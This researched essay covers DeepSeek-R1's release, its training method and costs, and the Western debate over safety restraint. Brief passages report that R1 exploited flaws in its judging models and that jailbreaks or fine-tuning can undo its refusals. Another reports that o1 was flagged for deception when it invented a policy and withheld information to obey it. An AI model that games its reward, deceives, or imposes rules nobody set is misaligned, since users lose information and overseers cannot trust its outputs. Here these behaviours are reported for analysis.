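# How the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1 shifted Western debate over safety restraint

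## What DeepSeek released and which safety precautions Western labs then had

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. On tests of mathematics and programming, it came close to o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI, at a far lower price. R1 is also open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Investors, AI companies and governments in the West reacted within days, and many people there asked whether Western developers could remain cautious and still compete.

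Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* traces DeepSeek to a 2023 side project of Liang Wenfeng. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, used AI to make trading decisions, and he had begun accumulating Nvidia chips in 2021. DeepSeek trained on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 version of US export controls, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The US restricted the H800 as well a year later. Despite these limits on chips, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, classed R1 as a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability available at the time.

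### What a reasoning model does

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which starts answering at once, a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in which it can try, check and abandon approaches. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, the full o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

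OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1. DeepSeek described its own method in some detail.

### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a general model it released in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its 671 billion parameters sit in many small sub-networks. Each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only some of these, so about 37 billion parameters are used at a time. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens of text and 2,048 H800 chips, and took a little under two months. V3's entire training cost $5.6 million at assumed rental prices, excluding all earlier research. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) point out in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that Google had used mixtures of experts in 2020 and that DeepSeek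 had published its own variant in January 2024.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first tried to turn this base model into a reasoning model using reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of good reasoning. They gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check, and had it write 16 attempts at each. A mathematical answer earned a reward if it matched the known result, and code earned one if it passed its test cases. The model earned a further reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers.

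The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for attempt *i* and *G* is the number of attempts. Training makes attempts with a positive score more probable and attempts with a negative score less probable, but limits how much one update can change the model. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and each earns one point. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, no attempt scores higher than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem. PPO, an older and more common method, needs a second network about the size of the model to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO does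 not need this network, which saves memory and computing power.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, according to a later revision of the paper. Mercer and colleagues, working from the January version, give a final score of 71.0%. As training went on, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to interrupt them with the word "wait" and recheck earlier steps, which nobody had taught it to do.

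R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so for R1 the team went back to the base model and added several training stages. They first trained it on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy. Next they fine-tuned it on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary writing tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness from separate models trained to judge answers. The harmlessness model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The team used these rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps R1 tended to exploit flaws in the judging models.

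R1 had some safety training. In a later revision of their paper, Guo and colleagues rate the model's inherent safety as moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They concede that jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals) can make it produce dangerous content, and that users could undo its protections by fine-tuning it further.

DeepSeek (2025) published R1 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification, along with six smaller models that it had trained on R1's output. It also let customers train other models on R1's answers, and users could read the full chain of thought. DeepSeek did not release its training data, which is why Mercer and colleagues class R1 as open-weight rather than truly open source. The method still spread quickly. Mercer and colleagues report that by 25 January a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and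 Technology had produced similar self-checking in a 7-billion-parameter model, using only 8,000 mathematics problems.

### From o1-preview to the Paris summit

Mercer and colleagues and Mok wrote within weeks of the release. Their accounts and the companies' own announcements give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 |
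| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and its technical report |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, releases a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 |
| Same week | President Donald Trump, newly in office, revokes Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety; the White House announces Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project |
| 27 January | US technology shares fall sharply, Nvidia's most of all |
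| Last week of January | DeepSeek's app leads Apple's chart of free apps in the US and 51 other countries |
| 29 January | OpenAI suggests that DeepSeek may have trained on the output of OpenAI's models |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini, a smaller and newer reasoning model |
| 2 February | OpenAI announces Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports |
| 10–11 February | Governments and companies meet in Paris for the AI Action Summit |

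R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after the full o1. Such gaps are one measure of a lead, or how much earlier one developer or country reaches a capability than another. They cover only public releases, and the lead in internal models can differ. For example, DeepSeek had used an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning before releasing V3 in December.

### Five kinds of safety restraint

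Safety restraint here means any step a developer or government takes that is meant to lower AI risk and may slow or limit development or release. In January 2025, Western restraint took five main forms: testing before release, withheld weights, hidden chains of thought, conditional pauses, and support for binding rules.

Testing before release was the most settled of these precautions at OpenAI. The company published the results in a system card, a document released with each new model. For o1, OpenAI (2024) covered refusals of harmful requests, jailbreaks, invented facts, bias, attacks by outside testers and tests for dangerous capabilities. The US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes also examined o1 before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 performed largely on a par with earlier models, except that it was better at cryptography challenges.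 The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. No law required OpenAI to give the institutes access. Four developers had promised such access at the 2023 Bletchley summit, but three had yet to provide it by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

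OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withheld the weights of their most capable models, while Meta and the French company Mistral published weights. The safety case for withholding weights is that safeguards on a deployed model work only as long as the developer alone holds the weights, as the research non-profit METR observes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Google could close the accounts of hackers who misused its Gemini model, as the Center for AI Safety noted, but nobody can track or cut off misuse of a model that people run on their own machines. How much harm a release does depends on its marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what already available models make possible. Withholding weights also protects a product that the company sells, so it is hard to say how much of the practice was restraint.

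The same doubt applies to hidden chains of thought. OpenAI showed o1 users a summary instead of the raw text. It wanted to monitor the raw chain for signs of manipulation, so it could not train company policy into it, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage. The monitoring was at an early stage. In a trial on about 100,000 synthetic prompts, OpenAI flagged 0.17% of responses as deceptive. In most of these, the model had imagined a policy and withheld information to comply with it.

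Conditional pauses existed mostly as written promises, called pause commitments, to stop training or deployment if the required safeguards were not ready. These commitments normally form part of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. A framework may also contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer change its safeguards according to what rivals do.

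The broadest such promise came from the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, but not DeepSeek. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. They also agree to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. If no safeguard can keep a risk below its threshold, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments are voluntary, and each company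 sets its own thresholds, though with outside advice.

When R1 appeared, that deadline was three weeks away. METR's first comparison of frameworks, from August 2024, had covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 METR counted 12 frameworks, two of them from companies outside the original 16. Eight of the frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, and seven set conditions for halting development. Shortly after the Paris summit, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise.

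Support for binding rules was the weakest of the five, judging by the statements about the Seoul commitments. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the voluntary commitments. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, saw the commitments as a foundation for domestic regulation, and IBM supported "effective regulation" in general terms. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic praised the commitments but did not call for legislation. These remarks were made for a press release, and a company might take a different position on an actual bill. In the US, the new administration had by then withdrawn Biden's order.

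### Costly restraint or changed beliefs

R1 may have shown that precautions of this kind had set Western labs back by 20 January 2025, for example through weeks spent on testing or users lost to a rival that gave its weights away. Or it may mainly have changed what investors, executives and ministers expected of Chinese competitors.

Both can be partly true. A lab might have lost a few weeks to safety tests while its government concluded that it was losing the race. The five kinds of restraint also need not have had the same drawbacks, since a lab that withholds weights gives up something different from one that runs another month of tests. A mistaken belief about a rival can lead a company to shorten its tests or a government to drop a rule.

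## Three readings of the episode

In the two months after the release, people in the West drew three conclusions from R1. Officials in the new US administration, and later OpenAI, argued that safety restraint put the West at a disadvantage it could no longer accept. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and several policy analysts thought R1 was roughly in line with existing trends, and that people were shocked because a Chinese company got there first. Yoshua Bengio and others concerned with AI safety worried more about the reaction than about the model. They wanted the US and China to accept restraint together before a race made that harder.

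### Restraint had been costly

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had just become the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, put this view most bluntly. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, he wrote that R1 showed how competitive the AI race would be and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks thought it obvious that China would not. Fortune (2025) objected on 28 January that China had recently adopted its own AI rules. That objection matters because Sacks was complaining as much about American companies facing a greater burden than Chinese ones as about the burden itself.

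Biden's order did impose rules on American developers. It also directed the Commerce Department to weigh the marginal risk of open-weight models, as the Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, noted in February. But in the remarks that the two news outlets quote, Sacks does not name any model that the order delayed.

In an interview reported in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks put the American lead at three to six months and said Chinese companies were catching up "very, very fast". He called R1 "basically comparable" to o1, which he said had come out about four months earlier, evidently counting from o1-preview rather than the full o1. Later in 2025, while arguing for fewer AI rules, he again estimated three to six months, according to PC Gamer. Either Chinese companies had stopped gaining or his estimates were too imprecise to show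 that they were still gaining.

Trump was less alarmed. In his *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), on 27 January, he said DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", but he also called it "positive" because American companies could adopt the cheaper method and spend less. He also doubted whether the reports were true. Just before discussing DeepSeek, he had praised his repeal of Biden's AI rules, but he did not say those rules had helped DeepSeek catch up. When a reporter later asked whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he said no.

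Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the comparison that stuck when he called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January (Fortune, 2025). Sputnik 1, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, was the first artificial satellite, and it frightened Americans who had assumed their country was ahead. Andreessen also admired R1. In another post, quoted in Kowatek's *Tech leaders respond to the rapid rise of DeepSeek*, he called the open model "a profound gift to the world".

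His firm soon explained the gift in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025), which recalled that Sputnik had prompted an expensive federal crash programme that put Americans on the moon by 1969. This is an argument for spending and effort, but it does not show that caution had held anyone back, and the American response to Sputnik expanded the role of government.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, made the case most fully on 13 March, seven weeks after R1, in the company's proposals to the White House science office for a national AI Action Plan. He thought R1 mattered as a gauge of the competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which he said was determined to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that America was still ahead, but that DeepSeek had shown "our lead is not wide and is narrowing".

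Lehane listed four advantages that he thought China had. As an authoritarian state, it can quickly marshal data, energy, talent and money. It can also press countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme to adopt Chinese AI. The other two advantages came from Western law. Lawmakers in American states had introduced 781 AI bills since the start of the year, and some state laws followed the EU's model. States can enforce their laws more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones, so American firms would bear the cost of compliance while Chinese firms carried on as before. In his account, copyright law also favoured China because its developers would train on whatever they liked, and if American companies lost the right to do so, the race was "effectively over".

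OpenAI proposed a voluntary bargain with the federal government. Companies would share what they knew about their models' capabilities and risks, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. The government would help them set standards and give them classified intelligence about threats. In return, participating companies would gain protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model safety that the governor had vetoed in September 2024. He conceded in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

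A bill that never took effect cannot have slowed OpenAI. Lehane wrote about burdens that state laws "could" impose, and he cited no safety rule or test that had already delayed the company. His letter is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI feared from future regulation, but weak evidence that past restraint had let DeepSeek catch up. The letter deals mainly with binding rules. Lehane did not blame pre-release testing, withheld weights, hidden chains of thought or pause commitments for the narrowing lead, and he wanted federal agencies to keep evaluating models. OpenAI would also have gained commercially from weaker liability and free use of copyrighted text, whatever China did.

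The case can be strong even without past delays. Suppose a Western lab leads by three months and a new law adds six weeks of work before each release. The lab loses about half its lead in public releases, even though its rival has done nothing new. If the lead were two years, the same six weeks would hardly matter. The same precautions can therefore take up a larger share of the lead as the gap closes, and it makes sense to ask for relief before the lead has gone. Sacks was still making a similar argument in January 2026, when he said that 1,200 different state laws could make America lose the race (Fortune, 2026).

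In full, the argument has four premises:

1. The Western lead is a matter of months and is shrinking.
2. Safety precautions delay Western models by enough to matter against so short a lead.
3. Chinese developers face no comparable delay.
4. Dropping the precautions would preserve the lead, and the lead is worth more than the safety that the precautions provide.

Sacks and Lehane argued mostly for premises 1 and 3. Neither offered a measurement to support premise 2, which is the one that would show restraint had a significant downside. Both largely took premise 4 for granted.

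### R1 mainly changed perceptions

Amodei made the most detailed case for this view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published the week after R1's release. Developers constantly find ways to get more out of each chip, so the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls every year. Amodei calculated that DeepSeek's savings were at best in line with this trend, and called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He thought people should have taken notice in December, when V3 came out. He found R1 much less interesting as engineering, because it essentially replicated o1.

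Amodei explained the speed of that replication by its timing. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and all the companies were spending so little on it that an increase from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. For a while, any company with a strong base model could turn it into a good reasoning model. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass once companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on the same stage of training. If he was right, the companies looked more evenly matched in January 2025 than they would a year or two later.

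Amodei thought the new development was that a Chinese company had been first to demonstrate the expected savings. He considered this geopolitically significant, but he still saw a longer American lead than Sacks did, judging DeepSeek's model to be close to American models seven to ten months older. Sacks had compared the public release dates of two reasoning models, whereas Amodei compared general models by when their developers had trained them. Both figures could be right, so any single statement about "the lead" is hard to interpret.

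Amodei also suspected that R1 attracted so much attention partly because users could read its chain of thought, which OpenAI hid in o1. If he was right, this precaution reduced public interest in o1 but not the model's capability.

Several policy analysts agreed that the reaction was out of proportion. The Internet Governance Project said that R1 "came as no surprise to followers of the field". RUSI, a British defence think tank, acknowledged the alarm in *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* but saw no turning point in the competition between the two countries. In an *Observer* column, *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, Malik (2025) thought the Sputnik analogy revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. The analogy is loose, since the Soviet Union reached orbit first, while DeepSeek matched a kind of model that an American company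 had already released.

The French international relations institute Ifri (2025) compared the episode with the alarm when Huawei launched smartphones with unexpectedly advanced chips. It described "recurring bouts of media frenzy" in the US and argued that Washington regularly singles out an adversary to stimulate its own technology sector. This last claim concerns motive, so it would need different evidence from a claim about technical trends.

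Other analysts thought people had good reason to be surprised. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described a widespread belief that the US had a decisive advantage in the best language models, partly because its companies could afford enormous amounts of computing power. R1 cast doubt on that belief because Chinese labs seemed to be finding new efficiencies without full access to the best chips. If so, the change in perceptions was at least partly a correction by investors and officials who had underestimated Chinese developers, even if specialists had revised their view months before.

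Amodei concluded that the export controls on chips mattered more after R1, though some people took the release as proof that they had failed. He argued that when training becomes cheaper, companies spend the same amount or more to train a smarter model instead of buying fewer chips, so the best models keep getting more expensive. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027.

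American companies would have those chips, but China might not. Amodei foresaw a bipolar world if China got them, in which both countries had such AI and China might take the lead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If China did not get them, only the US and its allies would have such AI for a time, and they might make their lead permanent by using it to build better AI. Chinese-made chips could not compete with American ones any time soon, so he thought well-enforced export controls would determine which of these happened.

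DeepSeek built R1 despite the controls, but Amodei did not think this showed that they had failed. He cited press reports that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth roughly $1 billion, and did not think the controls had ever been meant to stop a purchase of that size. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, but they would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. The reported mix of chips also suggested to him that the controls were having some effect. Some were weaker models that Nvidia could still sell to China, and others had probably arrived before the US banned them. Without controls, he argued, DeepSeek would have bought only the best ones.

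Amodei did not discuss the theft of model weights. A country that stole them would avoid the cost of training, though it would still need many chips to run the model on a large scale. He also runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, so he had a commercial interest in the policy he was defending.

Moreover, chip controls restrain China's labs, not Western ones. They could in principle make caution easier for Western labs, because a lab with a longer lead can spend another month on testing with less risk of being overtaken. Amodei did not make that argument in the essay. He wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models" than China's, which is close to what OpenAI told the White House in March.

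The view that R1 mainly changed perceptions rests on the first three of these premises, and Amodei's policy conclusion requires the fourth as well:

1. R1's cost and capability were close to what existing trends predicted.
2. Western labs were keeping up with those trends in spite of their precautions.
3. Investors and officials had believed that Chinese developers were further behind than they were.
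4. Access to chips will decide who leads, more than clever engineering or light regulation.

### Shared restraint became more urgent

Steven Adler, who had led safety research at OpenAI, announced his departure on 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares fell. In posts quoted in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), he called a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He said no lab knew how to solve alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems to human goals, and he thought a faster race made it less likely that anyone would solve it in time.

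Adler called the situation "a really bad equilibrium". Even if a lab sincerely wants to be careful, others can cut corners to catch up, so everyone speeds up. No lab can fix this by being more careful on its own. Adler hoped that the labs would speak openly about the "real safety regs" needed to stop it.

He announced his exit during the DeepSeek panic, but he had left in mid-November, as NDTV reported, so R1 was not his reason for leaving. The posts that Nolan quotes also don't mention DeepSeek. They describe a pattern that R1 might fit, but they are not evidence of how labs responded to R1. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Nolan also quotes, made a similarly general point when he called the competition "a race towards the edge of a cliff".

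Bengio was more impressed by o3, the next reasoning model from the American company OpenAI, than by R1. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) includes his note on developments since its 96 contributing experts had finished writing in early December. Most of the note concerns o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released. On one test of abstract reasoning, o3 had achieved a result that Bengio and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently. The note mentions R1 in one sentence, as evidence that researchers were reducing the cost of running models that use more computing power on each problem.

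He worried about R1's effect on the competition. In Paris on 6 February, he warned that a race to build ever more powerful AI could have "harmful" effects, according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). Before the summit, he also complained that effort was going into winning instead of making sure the technology was safe. "When you're in an arms race, ethics and safety tend to get sidelined," he said in remarks reported by DESIblitz.

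Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. His warnings at Davos in late January were about AI in general, but the institute responded directly to R1 in its newsletter. The institute's *The AI 'Shadow of Evil'* (2025) argued that R1 cast doubt on America's ability to stop other countries from catching up, and therefore on the point of racing at all. The institute urged people to stop describing AI development as a contest between the US and China. It wanted both countries to prioritize reducing risk, individually and ideally together.

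Tegmark defended cooperation in an interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation, arguing that calling AI an arms race makes it sound as if one side's gain must be the other's loss. He thought AI safety was more like aircraft safety standards, which work only if the whole system follows them. The comparison is weaker on the point that matters most to his opponents, because a country gains little from flying unsafe aircraft but might gain a good deal from being first to build a powerful AI system, at least if nothing goes wrong.

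These arguments combine into a case with four premises:

1. Nobody yet knows how to make the most capable future systems safe.
2. Developers who believe they are in a race spend less time and effort on safety.
3. The reaction to R1 strengthened that belief.
4. The US and China can restrain themselves together, or each has reason enough to do so alone.

Premise 4 is the hardest to support. There was some sign of cooperation that January, as the safety report had the backing of 30 countries, including the US and China. WSLS (2025) described this as rare. But the report was independent of those governments and did not recommend specific policies. Backing a survey of the science commits a country to much less than accepting limits on its own companies would. The voluntary commitments from Seoul placed more demands on developers, but DeepSeek had not signed them.

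### Where the three views overlap

Nobody quoted here thought that China had overtaken the US. Sacks said America had kept its lead. Lehane wrote that R1's reasoning was at best on a par with several American models'. He also reported that the cost of using AI of a given capability falls about tenfold every year, which makes a cheap model in January 2025 far less surprising. So OpenAI and Anthropic were close to agreement on R1. Both also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. In his letter, Lehane supported strict controls on chip exports to China and suggested extending them to more kinds of equipment.

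Although they disagreed about regulation, Lehane and Adler both thought that a careful developer can lose ground to a careless one. Lehane concluded that American states should not burden American companies with rules that their Chinese competitors escape, while Adler concluded that the labs needed real safety regulation. Either proposal would remove the disadvantage of being careful, Lehane's by reducing the burden on American firms and Adler's by holding other developers to the same rules. The choice between them depends heavily on whether anyone can get Chinese developers to accept such rules.

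All sides also raised safety. Lehane complained that DeepSeek's models were more likely to explain illegal activities such as identity fraud. In an interview with ChinaTalk podcast host Schneider, Amodei discussed DeepSeek's tendency to provide information about bioweapons. Bengio and Tegmark could have cited such findings to argue for common standards, while OpenAI treated them as a reason for countries to build on American models.

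A person can hold parts of several views. If R1 simply continued a known trend and investors and ministers misread it as a Western defeat, their reaction could do more harm than the model, as Bengio feared. But someone who accepts that R1 was on trend may also agree with Sacks that a lead of a few months leaves no room for new rules.

### Where they part

The three views differ on four questions. For each view, the table gives the answers that best fit its argument, even where its supporters did not address a question directly.

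| Disputed point | Restraint had been costly | R1 mainly changed perceptions | Shared restraint became more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large was the surprise? | Large, because the lead proved to be short | Small for specialists, large for investors and officials | Less important than the race it encouraged |
| Had caution cost the West its lead? | Yes, or it soon would | No, since Western labs were keeping up with the trend | Too little caution was the greater danger |
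| Did labs change their conduct? | They needed to move faster | They would put any savings into smarter models | They would speed up and cut corners |
| Did R1 move policy? | It confirmed that deregulation was right | It strengthened the case for chip controls | It pushed governments towards racing |

R1's cost and test scores can show whether DeepSeek had beaten the trend. Share prices and public statements reflect only what people had expected, so Nvidia's value could fall sharply even if the model was exactly on schedule.

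Sacks's claim depends on whether caution caused the loss of the lead. To answer that, one would need to know how many weeks each precaution added and whether the lab would otherwise have used those weeks to get further ahead. A month of safety tests delays a release but not necessarily research, and withholding weights may lose a company users without slowing its work.

The labs' conduct is easier to observe. Nolan reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 27 January to bring forward some releases. Release dates can show whether OpenAI kept the promise, and system cards can help show whether the company and its rivals tested less as a result. If they did, that would support Adler's and Bengio's fears, but it would not show that the earlier, longer tests had been a mistake, because a lab can rush in response to a threat it has overestimated.

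The timing of events makes R1's effect on policy hard to establish. Trump had revoked Biden's order before the market reaction, and Sacks cited R1 only afterwards as proof that the decision had been right. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris summit, which Lehane quoted with approval, came three weeks after the release. To show that R1 changed policy, one would have to find governments that changed course after 20 January and had not already planned to.

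## R1's cost and capability, and how investors reacted

In December, DeepSeek published a figure of less than $6 million for training V3, the general model underneath R1. Many people took this to be the cost of building a rival to o1. They also often confused it with the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, the price DeepSeek charged for using R1, and the company's total spending on chips and research. R1 can look astonishing or fairly ordinary, depending on which figure one uses and what one compares it with.

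### Four different costs

DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* attributes $5.328 million of this to the main training run, $238,000 to extending the length of text the model could handle, and $10,000 to the final fine-tuning. At $3 an hour, the same work would have cost $8.4 million. The figure excludes earlier research and test runs. As Mok points out, it also excludes what DeepSeek paid to buy the chips, because DeepSeek priced them as if it had rented them.

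Outsiders can check part of the claim. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, so its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Over the reported hours, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of an H800's maximum at 16-bit precision. That is plausible, especially as DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format. But Amodei noted that outsiders can verify only the model's size, not the number of tokens.

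R1's reinforcement learning cost far less, about $294,000 in computing time, *Nature* reported in September 2025. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites that figure alongside the cost of V3, and together they come to $5.9 million. Amodei had guessed in January 2025 that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap", and on this evidence he was right.

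The third figure is the price developers pay to build on a model through an application programming interface (API), which usually charges by the token. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens of input to R1 and $2.19 per million tokens of output. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes a similar ratio of 30 from the end of January 2025. The price difference between R1 and ordinary chatbots was smaller. At the prices Taboga lists, GPT-4o cost about 4.5 times as much as R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost five to seven times as much. Reasoning models also write more tokens per answer than chatbots do, so the difference in cost per task was probably even smaller.

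A price includes whatever profit the seller can get. OpenAI had little competition in reasoning models in the autumn of 2024, whereas any company could download R1 and sell access to it for slightly more than the cost of renting chips. Mercer and colleagues reported that by early February OpenAI had cut its prices twice within days. OpenAI may have chosen to sell at a loss, but the cuts suggest that part of the 27-fold price difference had been profit.

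DeepSeek's total spending is the least certain of the four. Amodei's figure of roughly $1 billion for 50,000 Hopper chips relied on a count by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. He guessed that the major American AI companies had only two to three times as many chips, so he thought DeepSeek's overall spending was "not vastly different" from theirs. Mok also cited unnamed experts who told Reuters that the investment could have exceeded $1 billion, and Gregory Allen of CSIS, who thought the full cost of training could be "much higher" than DeepSeek's figure. None of them had seen the company's accounts. Mok found substantive evidence against the way people used DeepSeek's own number, but not against the number itself.

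| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Chip time for training V3, at an assumed rent | Earlier research, test runs, buying the chips |
| About $294,000 | Chip time for R1's reinforcement learning | V3 itself |
| $2.19 per million output tokens | DeepSeek's price for using R1 | Any direct information about training costs |
| Roughly $1 billion or more | Outside estimates of the company's investment | No breakdown by model |

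The alarming comparison was between the first of these figures and the billions American companies were spending on data centres. A fair comparison would be between one model's chip time and another's.

### Whether V3 was on trend

Amodei made that comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his own company's model. One can write his calculation as a formula:

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{C}{g^{t/12} \times w}$$

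*C* is the cost of training the older American model, *g* is the factor by which the cost of a given level of capability falls each year, and *t* is the number of months between the two models. The last term, *w*, adjusts for the newer model being weaker. It is 2 if, at any given time, a model as weak as the newer one would cost half as much to build as a model as capable as the older one.

Amodei guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year and said that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so he expected a new model of the same quality to be three to four times cheaper. He judged V3 to be about two times weaker on this cost curve, which he considered generous to DeepSeek. That difference doubles the expected saving to as much as eightfold.

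Amodei would not give Sonnet's exact cost, only "a few $10M's". If it was $30 million, the trend implies a cost between $3.8 million and $5.3 million for a model like V3. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million, which is 5.4 times cheaper than $30 million and a slightly smaller reduction than the trend implies. Amodei therefore concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

The table starts from a $30 million model trained a year earlier and changes one input at a time. Amodei estimated every input except the $30 million, which is illustrative, and DeepSeek's own figure.

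| Assumptions | Expected cost | V3's reported cost compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold yearly fall, 12 months apart, V3 two times weaker | $3.8 million | 49% higher |
| Models 9 months apart | $5.3 million | 5% higher |
| Models 7 months apart | $6.7 million | 17% lower |
| V3 as good as the American model | $7.5 million | 26% lower |
| American model cost $50 million | $6.3 million | 11% lower |
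| Costs fall by a factor of 1.68 a year | $8.9 million | 38% lower |

The seven-month row uses the low end of Amodei's estimate that V3 trailed American models by seven to ten months. The factor of 1.68 comes from a 2020 paper by his team and covers only better algorithms. He thought progress had sped up since then and also wanted to include better engineering and hardware.

Changing any one assumption would not put V3 twice as far down the cost curve as expected, but changing several together would. If Sonnet cost $50 million, was nine months older than V3 and was no better, the trend predicts a cost of $17.7 million for V3, about three times what DeepSeek reported.

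The weakest input is probably the assumption that V3 was two times weaker. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests, though slightly worse than Sonnet on engineering tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a later SemiAnalysis comparison by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), gave V3 a combined score of 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. Amodei thought Sonnet remained far better at real programming work, based partly on internal Anthropic tests that outsiders cannot examine.

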